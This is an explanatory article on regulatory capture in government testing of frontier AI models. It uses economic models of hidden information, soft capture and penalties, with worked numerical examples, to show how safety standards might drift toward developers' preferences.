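# Regulatory capture and the drift of government AI safety standards toward developers' preferences

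## Who tests frontier AI for governments, and what regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines and road haulage. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence because governments have begun to test the most capable AI models and set safety standards for the companies that train them. Those companies know far more about their models than any government does, so the standards may drift over the years toward what the companies prefer.

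A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Britain and the United States announced the first public bodies to test these models in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes safety evaluations as central to these bodies' work. An evaluation gives a model a set of tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves in relation to a particular danger, such as help with a cyberattack or with a chemical or biological weapon.

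### From a test score to a decision

Testers usually start from a danger and work back to the abilities a person would need to cause it. They write tasks that stand in for those abilities, give them to the model, often many times, and score the attempts. Someone then compares the score with a threshold, the level at which the danger calls for a response. Every step leaves room for judgement. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), gives the example of booking a flight in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so they miss serious mistakes along the way. A tester who checks only the outcome therefore applies a more lenient standard than one who checks every step, even if both use the same written threshold.

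The American evaluator was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models not yet public, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators can't tell whether a model is able to carry out a dangerous request if it refuses.

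Setting the threshold, running the test and acting on the result are separate jobs. In car safety, one American agency does all three. The Associated Press, contrasting car safety with AI, notes that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. For frontier models, these jobs are split up. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It puts the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, in charge of deciding when a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The benchmarking process is classified, and NIST has only a consulting role. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other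 trusted partners receive it. The order does not ban covered models or authorise a compulsory licence or permit.

Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the same director both sets this threshold and judges which models meet it, and that no outsider can catch an error. The car agency combines much the same roles but publishes its work, so the objection is persuasive mainly because of the secrecy.

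### What the three public bodies may do

A government evaluator measures and reports, while a regulator can also order a company to do something or forbid it, and punish a refusal. Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers. This was still true of the British and American ones two years later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to heed CAISI. In 2026, the US government used the Commerce Department's export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before, with little effect on the decision. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cannot order a developer to do anything either, though its work feeds into other agencies that can.

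The European Union's AI Office is a regulator as well as a tester. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission, acting through the Office, require a developer to produce documents and open a model for evaluation. The Commission may also call for measures against a risk, up to withdrawing the model from the market. From August 2026, the Act also lets the Commission fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

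CAISI is now called CAISSI. In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the office as industry's main point of contact in the government. CAISSI also has the task of helping industry develop voluntary standards, so the same office tests the companies and assists them.

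| Body, late 2026 | May demand | May forbid | May publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Nothing by law; developers cooperate by choice | Nothing | Research and findings; developers also print some findings in their own model documents |
| CAISSI | Nothing by law; access rests on voluntary agreements | Nothing | Guidance and drafts for comment; no reports on models since the administration halted them in June 2026 |
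| EU AI Office | Documents, information, and access to a model for evaluation | Can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, with fines for refusal | Codes of practice and guidance, within the Act's duty of confidentiality |

The halt applies to CAISSI's assessments of particular models, but the center still issues guidance. In November 2026 it asked for public comment on a NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a model gives its user.

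### What scholars mean by capture

One of the oldest descriptions of regulatory capture is a private letter from 1892, reprinted in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014). Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the Commission met the popular demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that with age it would grow more inclined "to take the business and railroad view of things".

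Marver Bernstein, a political scientist, developed this idea into a theory in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He argued that agencies pass through gestation, youth, maturity and old age. Public anger at some abuse leads to a commission's creation. In its youth, the commission is keen but inexperienced, and it faces firms with better lawyers and more information. Then public attention moves elsewhere, and the mature commission, lacking political support, comes to rely on good relations with the industry. In old age it mainly protects existing arrangements. The British and American AI evaluators are three years old, so on Bernstein's account, an absence of capture so far would be weak evidence that they will avoid it later.

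The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit from the start. His examples were state weight limits on trucks, which suited the railways, and occupational licences, which keep newcomers out of a trade. Ernesto Dal Bó's review "Regulatory Capture" (2006) distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of the term. In the broad sense, capture is any process by which special interests affect what the state does. In the narrow sense, it is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that supervise them. Neither sense fits frontier AI very well, because the broad one includes every successful act of lobbying, and the narrow one presupposes a monopoly and an agency with powers over it. UK AISI and CAISI have no such powers over AI developers.

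Carpenter and Moss propose a definition that falls between the two. They define capture as a result or process in which regulation, in law or application, turns consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Because this includes application, a lax reading of a strict rule can count. Benefit to the industry is not enough, because a rule that serves the public may also suit the companies, and so may an honest mistake.

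They also grade capture by its harm. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes regulation less valuable, but the public is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new law and agency. The grade depends on the net effect on the public, not the regulator's motives, so an agency whose officials care only about the industry is still weakly captured if the public gains on balance. An AI evaluator with a lenient threshold that still caught the most dangerous models would be weakly captured if developers had brought about the leniency. A testing programme that only reassured people, much like the regulation Olney recommended to the railways, would come close to strong capture if it led them to drop other precautions.

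Anyone who alleges capture should, in Carpenter and Moss's view, do the following:

- offer a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning a stated account of it that argument or evidence could overturn;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

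Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars and journalists seldom show the intent and action needed to prove capture. When financial regulators miss a fraud and their staff move between Washington and Wall Street, for example, commentators call the agency captured. The suspicion is reasonable, but it rests on opportunity and motive. Stigler encouraged this habit by telling researchers to infer a regulation's real purpose from its effects. As the economist Roger Noll pointed out, every regulation moves money around, so a search for winners will always find some. Carpenter and Moss consider the former Civil Aeronautics Board's regulation of entry into air transport the nearest to a fully proven case in the United States, but even there they find the evidence of intent and action incomplete.

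They concede that so high a bar will leave some real capture undiagnosed. This problem is probably worse for frontier AI than for airlines, because much of the dealing between developers and evaluators takes place under confidentiality terms or in classified settings, where letters like Olney's are unlikely to become public soon. It therefore helps to have a second concept that an outsider can check without knowing anyone's motives.

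### Telling drift from learning

Drift is the movement of a standard, or of its application, toward developers' preferences that new evidence about risk does not explain. To look for it one needs four records: the earlier standard, the standard the developers asked for, the later standard, and the evidence about risk that arrived in between. Where the standard is a number, the comparison is simple arithmetic. Let *t*₀ be the earlier threshold, *a* the one developers asked for, *t*₁ the later one, and *e* the change that the new evidence would justify by itself. The unexplained movement is

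*u* = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) − *e*

and there is drift if *u* is not zero and has the same sign as *a* − *t*₀, the direction of the developers' request.

In a hypothetical case, a government evaluator asks volunteers without security training to break into a practice network. Half have a model's help and half have only a web search. The evaluator classes the model as dangerous if the first group's success rate is at least 10 percentage points higher. Developers ask for 20 points instead. A year later the evaluator raises the threshold to 18, which clearly loosens the standard and moves it 80% of the way to what developers requested.

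This could be learning. Suppose an independent team found that only half of the people who break into the practice network can break into a real one. The evaluator had always meant to catch a 10-point rise in real break-ins, which now corresponds to a 20-point rise in the exercise. The evidence justifies a change of 10, so *u* = 8 − 10 = −2. The developers got most of what they wanted, but there was no drift, because the new threshold is slightly stricter than the evidence required. If the study had supported a threshold of only 13, then *e* would be 3 and *u* would be 5, meaning that three points of the change were learning and five were drift.

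If there is no new evidence, all eight points are drift, but the reason for it can't be worked out from the arithmetic. A newly elected government may have announced that it would accept more risk in return for earlier use of better models, defended this in parliament and instructed the evaluator accordingly. That is a political choice, though others may think it a bad one. Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation that voters have approved less likely to be capture than a loosening inside an agency. They also accept that legislatures can be captured, so it would still matter who had persuaded the ministers.

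In a different version of the story, the evaluator's staff advised keeping the threshold at 10, but the developers threatened to end their voluntary cooperation unless it was raised. The managers gave way within weeks. The developers' internal messages show that they expected more break-ins as a result. The evaluator's published aim, to catch a 10-point rise in real break-ins, can serve as the model of the public interest, and the industry knowingly pushed the policy away from it. This version includes all the evidence that Carpenter and Moss ask for. However, their definition also requires that regulation turn "consistently or repeatedly", so a single episode would not establish capture unless the pattern recurred.

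The formula also measures drift when a threshold stays the same. If a study showed that the exercise understates the danger and justified tightening the threshold from 10 points to 6, an evaluator that kept it at 10 would have *u* = 0 − (−4) = 4. This kind of drift may be the easiest to overlook in a field where the evidence changes every few months, because there is no change to announce.

The term *e* is the hardest to establish, because reasonable experts will disagree about what a study justifies, and if the developers ran the study, the estimate may already favor them. The other terms are easier to establish, but only where governments publish them. The NSA's threshold for covered frontier models rests on a classified process, so nobody outside that process can compare this year's figure with last year's.

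The request *a* does not always point toward looser rules. Carpenter and Moss distinguish corrosive capture, in which firms weaken a rule or its enforcement, from the older worry about entry barriers, in which established firms want regulation because it burdens their rivals. The economist W. Kip Viscusi thought the American standard for cotton dust had become an entry barrier, because large firms stopped arguing for changes once they had paid to comply, presumably because the expense now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia, the difficulty of changing any American rule, or public support would explain the silence equally well. Similarly, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American evaluator more money and support, according to the Associated Press, and it may want sound testing, hurdles that smaller rivals would struggle to clear, or both. A large developer could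 also favour a costly set of tests for everyone and a lenient pass mark for its own models. Anyone who claims to have found drift therefore has to name the developers whose request *a* represents and the part of the standard they wanted to change.

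## Setting a standard when the developer knows more than the government

Measuring drift requires knowing where an honest government would have set the standard. That standard usually differs from the one a fully informed government would set, because a government that can't see a developer's costs does best to ask too little of some developers and overpay others, even without any lobbying. Economists worked this out in the 1980s for regulated monopolies. This makes capture harder to recognise, since some leniency toward the industry is there from the start.

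Economists distinguish hidden types from hidden actions. A hidden type is a fact that already holds when the government sets its terms, such as what safety work costs a developer or how dangerous its new model is. A hidden action is something the developer does afterwards, such as cutting a round of testing short. A government can sometimes get developers to reveal their type by offering them a choice of terms. To deter hidden actions, it needs inspections and penalties, or rewards that depend on results.

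### Two developers and one unknown cost

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, studied how to regulate a monopoly when the regulator does not know its costs. In their model, the firm reports its cost and the regulator uses the report to set a price and a subsidy. The regulator must set them so that the firm never makes a loss and never gains from a false report. Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, use a standard simplified version with two possible costs, which is easy to apply to AI.

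Suppose a government wants a developer to do *q* rounds of safety work, where a round means testing a model and fixing its faults. The value to the public, in millions of dollars, is *S*(*q*) = 20*q* − *q*²/2. An extra round is worth about *S*′(*q*) = 20 − *q*, so each round adds less than the one before. A round costs the developer either θL = 2 or θH = 4. The developer knows which, but the government knows only that the probability ν of the low cost is ½. The government pays *t* for the work, so the developer gains *t* − θ*q* and the public gains *S*(*q*) − *t*.

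If the government knew the developer's cost, it would add rounds until the last one was worth exactly what it cost. That means 18 rounds from a low-cost developer and 16 from a high-cost one. The government would pay just enough to cover the developer's costs, which is 36 for the 18 rounds and 64 for the 16. The public surplus would be 162 with the low-cost developer and 128 with the high-cost one, or 145 on average.

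These offers fail when the government can't see the developer's costs. A low-cost developer that claims high costs receives 64 for 16 rounds that cost it only 32, and keeps the other 32, whereas it would keep nothing if it told the truth. Both kinds of developer would therefore claim high costs, and the public would get 128 whichever kind it was dealing with. In practice, the claim might be a consultation response that calls a proposed test ruinously expensive. Agrell and Gautier give an example from American workplace safety. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration regulated vinyl chloride in 1974, it relied on an estimate by industry consultants that compliance would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. An overestimate is consistent with the model, though the consultants may just have been wrong.

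The government can do better by offering two contracts and letting the developer choose. The contracts have to satisfy two constraints:

- *t*L − 2*q*L ≥ *t*H − 2*q*H, so that a low-cost developer gains nothing by claiming high costs;
- *t*H − 4*q*H ≥ 0, so that a high-cost developer does not make a loss.

A low-cost developer must also not lose money, and a high-cost developer must not gain by claiming low costs. The best pair of contracts meets both conditions automatically. The government pays no more than it has to, so *t*H = 4*q*H and *t*L = 2*q*L + 2*q*H. The last term, 2*q*H, is the information rent. It equals the profit a low-cost developer would make by taking the high-cost contract, which is the cost difference Δθ = 2 multiplied by the work in that contract.

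Every round in the high-cost contract therefore makes the low-cost contract more expensive too. The table shows what happens as the government reduces the work in the high-cost contract while keeping the low-cost contract at 18 rounds.

| Rounds in the high-cost contract | Rent of a low-cost developer | Public surplus if cost is high | Public surplus if cost is low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
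| 16 | 32 | 128 | 130 | 129 |
| 15 | 30 | 127.5 | 132 | 129.75 |
| 14 | 28 | 126 | 134 | 130 |
| 13 | 26 | 123.5 | 136 | 129.75 |

The government does best with 14 rounds. The general condition is

*S*′(*q*H) = θH + [ν/(1 − ν)]Δθ

which here gives 20 − *q*H = 4 + 2. The second term on the right is the rent that an extra round adds, weighted by how likely the government is to pay it. The low-cost developer still does 18 rounds, because changing that number would not affect anyone's temptation to lie.

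Hidden information has reduced the average public surplus from 145 to 130. Of the 15 lost, 14 goes to the developer as average rent. The remaining 1 is the net value of safety work that nobody does, even though it would have been worth more than it cost.

An outsider who later saw the accounts would find that the government had paid 64 for work costing 36, or had accepted 14 rounds when 16 were worthwhile. Both look like favours to the industry, but an honest government that knew less than the developer would do the same, so drift should be measured from 14 rounds rather than 16.

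The baseline can also fall when the government learns that more developers have low costs. If new evidence shows that three-quarters do, the condition becomes 20 − *q*H = 4 + 3 × 2, and the work in the high-cost contract falls from 14 rounds to 10. The government is justified in asking less of developers that report high costs because it is now more likely to be paying the rent. If more than eight-ninths had low costs, it should offer high-cost developers no contract at all. An evaluator's report on a particular developer also changes ν, and the more accurate the report, the smaller the expected rent.

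This assumes that the government prefers to leave money with the public rather than with the developer. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, describe the same condition in Baron and Myerson's original model, where every firm except the lowest-cost one prices above its marginal cost if the regulator cares more about consumers than about profits. A government that valued both equally would not mind the rent and would keep the high-cost contract at 16 rounds.

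### Effort and repeated dealings

In Baron and Myerson's model, the regulator can't observe the firm's costs. Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, studied a regulator that can observe costs afterwards but can't tell why they are high, because the firm's type and its actions are both hidden. They developed the approach further in a 1993 book. A developer's accounts, for example, might show a large safety budget without revealing whether the model was hard to make safe or the testing was badly run.

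If the government pays a fixed price, the developer has good reason to work efficiently because it keeps every dollar it saves, but a developer with low costs collects a large rent. Reimbursing the whole bill removes both the rent and the reason to economise. As Laffont and Tirole (1988) summarise the earlier result, the best contracts share cost overruns in a fixed proportion. With a target of 56, a bill of 66 and a government share of 40%, the government pays 4 of the extra 10 and the developer pays 6. Developers with low costs choose contracts closer to a fixed price because they expect to keep what they save.

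The 1988 paper extends the analysis to firms and regulators that deal with each other repeatedly, where a problem called ratcheting arises. In the example above, a low-cost developer that picks the 18-round contract this year reveals its cost. Next year the government can demand 18 rounds for 36, which leaves the developer no profit. If the developer claims high costs, it keeps 28 this year. A government that believed the claim would then offer 64 for 16 rounds next year, of which the developer would keep 32. To reveal its cost now, the developer would therefore need to be paid 96, which covers the 36 it spends and the 60 it gives up. But at that price a high-cost developer would also take the 18-round contract, spend 72, keep 24 and refuse next year's terms.

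So with these amounts of work, no pair of payments lets the government tell the two developers apart unless it can commit to not using what it learns. The problem is likely to be serious for frontier AI because governments deal with the same few companies each time a new model appears, and a developer that makes a difficult test look easy may expect a harder one next time.

### Standards without payment

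Governments rarely pay developers for safety work, so some other incentive has to replace the payment *t*. Government contracts could do this if they were open only to developers that met a demanding standard. The strength of the incentive would depend on how much a company wanted government business, which the government may not know.

Another possible substitute is a law that limits the liability of developers that carry out the agreed work. However, this protection is worth most to developers whose models are most likely to hurt someone, so it could attract the riskiest companies. It would also leave injured people unable to recover their losses.

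Congress could also offer pre-emption, a federal law that overrides the states' own AI rules. This could be worth a lot to the industry, but every developer would receive it, whatever its costs, unless the law limited it to those that accepted stricter terms. Without that limit, pre-emption could win the industry's consent to a general standard without revealing which developers could afford to do more.

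Many regulators have no authority to tax or subsidise, so Amador and Bagwell examine what a regulator should do without making or collecting payments. Under certain conditions on costs and demand, they find that the best policy is a single price cap for all firms. The best cap may be so low that the firms with the highest costs shut down.

A safety standard without payment works similarly. Suppose that releasing a model is worth 60 to either developer, that each pays for its own safety work, and that the government cares only about *S*(*q*), which peaks at 20 rounds. The public gets nothing from an unreleased model. With full information, the government would require 20 rounds of a low-cost developer, at a cost of 40, and 15 of a high-cost one, which would then break even. If costs are hidden, offering a choice between 15 and 20 rounds is useless because both developers would pick 15, so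 the government has to set one minimum for everyone. At 15 rounds, the public gets 187.5. At 20, it gets 200 from a low-cost developer and nothing from a high-cost one, which withdraws, so the average is 100. The stricter minimum would be better only if more than about 94% of developers had low costs.

The honest standard is again lower than a fully informed government would choose, but now the low-cost developer is the one that does too little. With payment, a low-cost developer benefits when the government asks for more work in the high-cost contract, because each extra round raises its rent by 2. Without payment, each extra round is an expense, so every developer has a reason to say that a higher minimum would drive it out of the market. Frontier AI looks more like the case without payment, though a large developer may still want a high minimum if it expects rivals to withdraw.

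### Penalties for what the government cannot see

Once a standard exists, a developer can save money by quietly ignoring part of it. If it cares only about money, it will comply when

*p* × *F* > *s*

where *p* is the probability that the government detects and proves the violation, *F* is the penalty and *s* is the saving from non-compliance. For UK AISI and CAISSI *F* is zero, so any deterrence has to come from elsewhere, such as customers, courts or other agencies.

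Suppose a large developer could save $30 million by skipping some safety work. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. If the omission counted as one violation, the developer would be $29 million ahead even if the state were certain to catch it. The penalty would exceed the saving only if the state could prove more than 30 separate violations. How a court counts violations could therefore matter more than how often the state inspects.

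The EU's AI Act caps fines at 3% of turnover, which is $600 million for this developer, so a detection probability just above 5% would be enough if the European Commission imposed the maximum. If the Commission usually fined companies a tenth of the maximum, the developer would expect to pay $60 million when caught, and *p* would have to exceed 50%. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, the Act's alternative cap of €15 million would apply, so the fine would be less than a saving of €30 million even if detection were certain.

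These sums leave out other losses. Withdrawing a model might cost a large developer far more than the fine, and a public finding of misconduct could drive customers away. Still, a strict standard and a large headline penalty may change very little if the government seldom finds violations. Better access to models would help by raising *p*.

### Regulation models built for AI

The computer science paper *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) adapts this kind of analysis to AI. It considers a regulator that sees only a model's results on a sample of tests. To enter the market, a provider pays a fee *C* and chooses a licence, which sets how much it may earn, up to a ceiling *R*, depending on the test results. The scheme works perfectly if every compliant provider can expect to earn more than the fee under at least one licence, and no provider that breaks the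 rules can expect to earn it back under any.

In the simplest case, a provider earns *R* if its model passes a test and nothing if it fails. One of the experiments has a fee of 15 and a ceiling of 250, so the test may pass non-compliant models at most 6% of the time (15/250). The logic resembles the deterrence condition, except that the provider pays in advance and the regulator does not have to prove a violation.

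The main theorem of Singh and colleagues is that such a scheme exists only if the set of non-compliant results is closed and convex. Convexity means that any random mixture of two failing models must also fail. Many reasonable standards do not meet this condition. Suppose a model may answer at most 15% of dangerous requests about cyberattacks and at most 15% of those about biology. One model answers 20% of the cyber requests and none of the biology requests, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that sends each request to one of them at random will answer 10% of each kind and pass.

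No set of licences can admit this mixture and exclude both models. Under any licence, the mixture's expected earnings are the average of the two models' expected earnings, so if neither model recovers the fee, the mixture won't either. The regulator therefore has to exclude a compliant provider or admit a failing one. This is a problem for checklists, the usual form of a standard that covers several dangers. The regulator can treat every mixture of failing models as a failure, which excludes some compliant providers, or combine the requirements into one weighted average, which lets a good score on biology make up for a bad one on cyberattacks.

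The theorem is mathematically sound, but its assumptions make the regulator's job easier. It assumes that providers act rationally and know how their own models will perform, and that the regulator can charge a fee and limit earnings. The experiments use simulated data and image classifiers, including one that sorts birds by habitat, so they provide little evidence about how frontier developers would react.

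A plain minimum standard has another weakness. If developers gain nothing by exceeding the minimum, they will spend just enough to reach it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme to correct this. Every developer must submit its model, and the regulator bars those below the threshold. The regulator then pairs the remaining models at random and gives the safer one in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction because the losers don't get back what they spent.

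Each developer does best by spending the price of reaching the threshold plus an amount that grows with the value it places on the premium. For example, if these values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, a developer that values the premium at 0.4 would spend 0.16 more than the threshold requires. On this scale, 1 is the most that release and premium together could be worth to any developer. In simulations by Bornstein and colleagues, the auction raised spending on compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with a threshold alone.

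These gains depend on the regulator being able to measure safety as a single number and on extra spending always improving safety. The evidence for the second assumption comes from image classifiers that guess a person's gender. As the share of minority faces in the training data rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates between racial groups fell from 22.55 to 9.38. Spending probably does not reduce the dangers of a frontier model so predictably. If the official test is flawed, the premium would also reward developers for training models to score well on it without making them safer.

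*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a market with no hidden information, in which companies always obey the law. A general-purpose developer does some safety work, a specialist company adapts the developer's AI model for a particular use and does more, and the two share the revenue. A weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialist can still make the final product less safe.

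In the main numerical example, the developer brings safety up to 0.25 without regulation and the specialist raises it to 0.50. Requiring the specialist to reach at least 0.49 lowers the final level to 0.49. The reason is clearest if the two still split revenue equally. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway, so it cuts its own safety work to zero. Its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the specialist's falls almost to nothing. With this equal split, the formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 would lower safety to that minimum, so safety could fall by as much as a quarter.

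Minimums for both companies can have the opposite effect. In Laufer and colleagues' model, requiring 0.5 of the developer and 1 of the specialist doubles safety to 1, and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each wanted the other to do more, but neither could trust the other's promise to do so until the law made it credible. This gives developers an innocent reason to ask for regulation of their own industry. A standard can also suit the companies and be ineffective, or even harmful, without anyone having captured the regulator. Because the model leaves out cheating and uncertainty about safety, we can't use it to estimate how large either effect would be in practice.

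### Hidden risk and shared ignorance

It is harder for the government to learn how dangerous a model is than how much safety work costs its developer. The pair of contracts worked because the same work would cost the two developers different amounts. If their models differ only in how much harm they could do to other people, and safety work costs both developers the same, they will rank every contract in the same order, so no menu of contracts can show which model is more dangerous. If the government demands less work from safer models, each developer will say that its model is safe. The government therefore needs evidence about the model itself, which is the main reason to have an evaluator.

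The developer may not know how dangerous its AI system is either. Most of the models described above assume that the developer knows its own type, but a new system can have abilities that nobody has looked for. Even a thorough test leaves some doubt because a system that fails on one sample of cases may pass on another, as Singh and colleagues point out.

When only the cost is uncertain, the public loses little if neither side knows it. If neither side in the first example knew whether a round would cost 2 or 4, the government could plan on the average of 3 and pay 51 for 17 rounds. The public surplus would be 144.5, almost as much as with full information and far more than the 130 it gets when only the developer knows. But this arrangement is fragile, because the developer would gain by secretly finding out its cost before signing. It could then accept if the cost was low, gaining 17, and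 refuse if it was high, for an average gain of 8.5.

A developer that has to delay or repair any model it knows to be dangerous may prefer not to run tests that could reveal the danger. The fear of causing a disaster, and of being sued for one, weakens this incentive. But a standard that applies only to known dangers still gives developers a reason to avoid testing, so an honest government would have to require the tests as well as a response to their results.

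## Relying on evidence that the developer supplies

An evaluator that needs evidence about a developer can run its own tests or use the developer's results. The developer's results cost the evaluator nothing and are often ready first. Agrell and Gautier argued in 2010 that this saving is enough to produce capture, even if nobody offers a bribe or a job. They call this soft capture. The *Scandinavian Journal of Economics* published the final version of their paper in 2017.

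### Capture without a bargain

The model has a political principal (a government or legislature), a regulator and a firm. Only the firm knows its costs. The government offers the regulator a payment for a report on them, and the regulator can spend an amount *m* to produce one. The report indicates either a high or a low cost, and its accuracy µ is the probability that it is correct, so 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is certainty. The government reads the report and draws up a pair of contracts like those in the previous section, and the firm picks one.

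In the running example, a developer is equally likely to have low or high costs. Suppose an evaluator's signal about those costs is right 80% of the time. If it indicates low costs, the government becomes 80% sure that costs are low and cuts the high-cost contract from 14 rounds of safety work to 8 to reduce the information rent. If it indicates high costs, the government raises that contract to 15.5 rounds. A low-cost developer's rent is 2 for each round in the high-cost contract, so it is 16 when the evaluator is right and 31 when the evaluator is wrong. The average is 19, compared with 28 without a signal. The public surplus rises from 130 to 132.25, so the government should buy the signal if it costs less than 2.25.

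Now suppose the developer gives the evaluator a free study of the developer's costs with an accuracy of only 0.6. The government can see that a report exists, but it can't see who did the work or how good it is. The evaluator can therefore forward the developer's study, collect the payment for doing its own and keep the *m* it would have spent. The developer also gains, because a less accurate signal leaves a low-cost developer with a rent of 22 instead of 19. Neither has to promise the other anything, so an investigator looking for a letter like Richard Olney's would find only that the developer responded to a consultation and the agency read the response.

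| Signal | Accuracy the government assumes | Rent of a low-cost developer | Average public surplus, before paying the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28 | 130 |
| Evaluator's own, accuracy 0.8 | 0.8 | 19 | 132.25 |
| Developer's, accuracy 0.6, passed off as the evaluator's | 0.8 | 22 | 127.56 |
| Developer's, accuracy 0.6, honestly labelled | 0.6 | 27.33 | 130.17 |

The disguised signal leaves the public worse off than no signal. The government cuts the high-cost contract to 8 rounds whenever the report indicates low costs. It expects to do this to a high-cost developer by mistake only 20% of the time, but it does so 40% of the time, so a high-cost developer's safety work falls from an average of 14 rounds without a signal to 12.5. Contracts designed for an accuracy of 0.8 are better than no signal only if the true accuracy is above about 0.70. If the government knows how weak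 the same study is, the study does no harm, because the government adjusts the contracts only slightly. Here, the harm from false confidence, compared with acknowledged ignorance, is larger than the whole benefit of a good evaluator.

The developer would also prefer the government to have no signal, because the developer would then keep 28. It supplies the weak study only to keep the evaluator from producing a better one. The government therefore can't save money by paying less for a report it knows is second-hand. If the payment fell below *m*, the evaluator would never run its own tests, and the developer would have no reason to supply anything.

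### Why a government might put up with it

A government that suspects an evaluator of using the developer's evidence in place of its own work can do without the report, accept it with that limitation in mind, or give the evaluator a reason to do the work. Agrell and Gautier propose the third option, with the regulator paid according to results. Once the firm has chosen a contract, the government knows the firm's true costs and can check the report against them.

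Suppose testing costs the evaluator 1. The evaluator's own signal is right 80% of the time and the developer's 60%, so testing raises the evaluator's chance of being right by 20 percentage points. A bonus for being right must therefore be at least 5 to cover the cost of testing. The evaluator would collect this bonus 80% of the time, so the government would pay 4 on average. This would leave the public with 128.25, less than it gets with no report. In this example, the bonus is worth paying only if testing costs less than about 0.56.

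Paying for results also brings back the motive for ordinary corruption, which is absent under soft capture. The low-cost developer loses 3 when the evaluator does its own work, so it would pay up to 3 to prevent this, and the government would have to outbid it.

A government may therefore do better to knowingly tolerate soft capture. If the developer's study had an accuracy of 0.75, an honest label would bring the surplus to 131.33, or 130.33 after the evaluator's payment of 1, which is slightly better than with no report. Inducing the evaluator to improve on a study that accurate would take a bonus of 20 and cost 16 on average. Agrell and Gautier find more generally that the government tolerates capture when the firm's evidence is fairly accurate and the regulator's would be only a little better.

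The regulator's expertise still matters when developers supply the evidence. A firm that can choose the quality of its evidence will make it just good enough to keep the government from fighting for something better. It therefore has to send good studies to a competent regulator, but can send a weak one poor studies or none. A finance ministry might conclude that an AI evaluator that mostly reviews developers' results needs fewer engineers. On this account, the developers' evidence would get worse after the engineers left.

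Agrell and Gautier offer cases rather than a statistical test. In 2001 the Swedish government asked its energy regulator, which supervised 180 electricity distributors, to regulate the quality of their service. The regulator endorsed a voluntary scheme, written by the distributors' own association, that repaid customers for power cuts. When parliament later pressed for independent rules, the regulator's 2005 proposal took its structure and repayment amounts from the industry scheme. This looks like soft capture, but the industry scheme may also have been a sensible one. To tell, a researcher would need to know what the regulator would have proposed after doing its own work, and soft capture prevents anyone from finding that out.

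The model also assumes that the regulator cares about pay and effort but not about whether the report is right. Many people who test AI models for a government presumably do care, which would make them harder to capture than the model's regulator. However, a conscientious evaluator with three weeks and a small staff faces much the same choice, because time spent repeating a developer's test can't be spent testing for another danger.

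### Arguments the regulator cannot follow

The regulator in Agrell and Gautier's model knows that the firm's evidence is inferior. In *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, Hakenes and Schnabel (2013) study a regulator who may not be able to tell whether the evidence is inferior. They wanted to explain why bank supervisors before the 2008 financial crisis approved risk calculations that let some banks reduce their capital to 2% of their assets.

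In the main example, half the banks are good and half are bad, and only the bank itself knows which kind it is. A good bank gets into distress 20% of the time and a bad one 80%. Strict regulation costs society 4.4, while distress at a loosely regulated bank costs 10. The regulator should therefore regulate a bank loosely only if it is at least 60% sure that the bank is good, because the chance of distress is then at most 44% and the expected cost at most 4.4.

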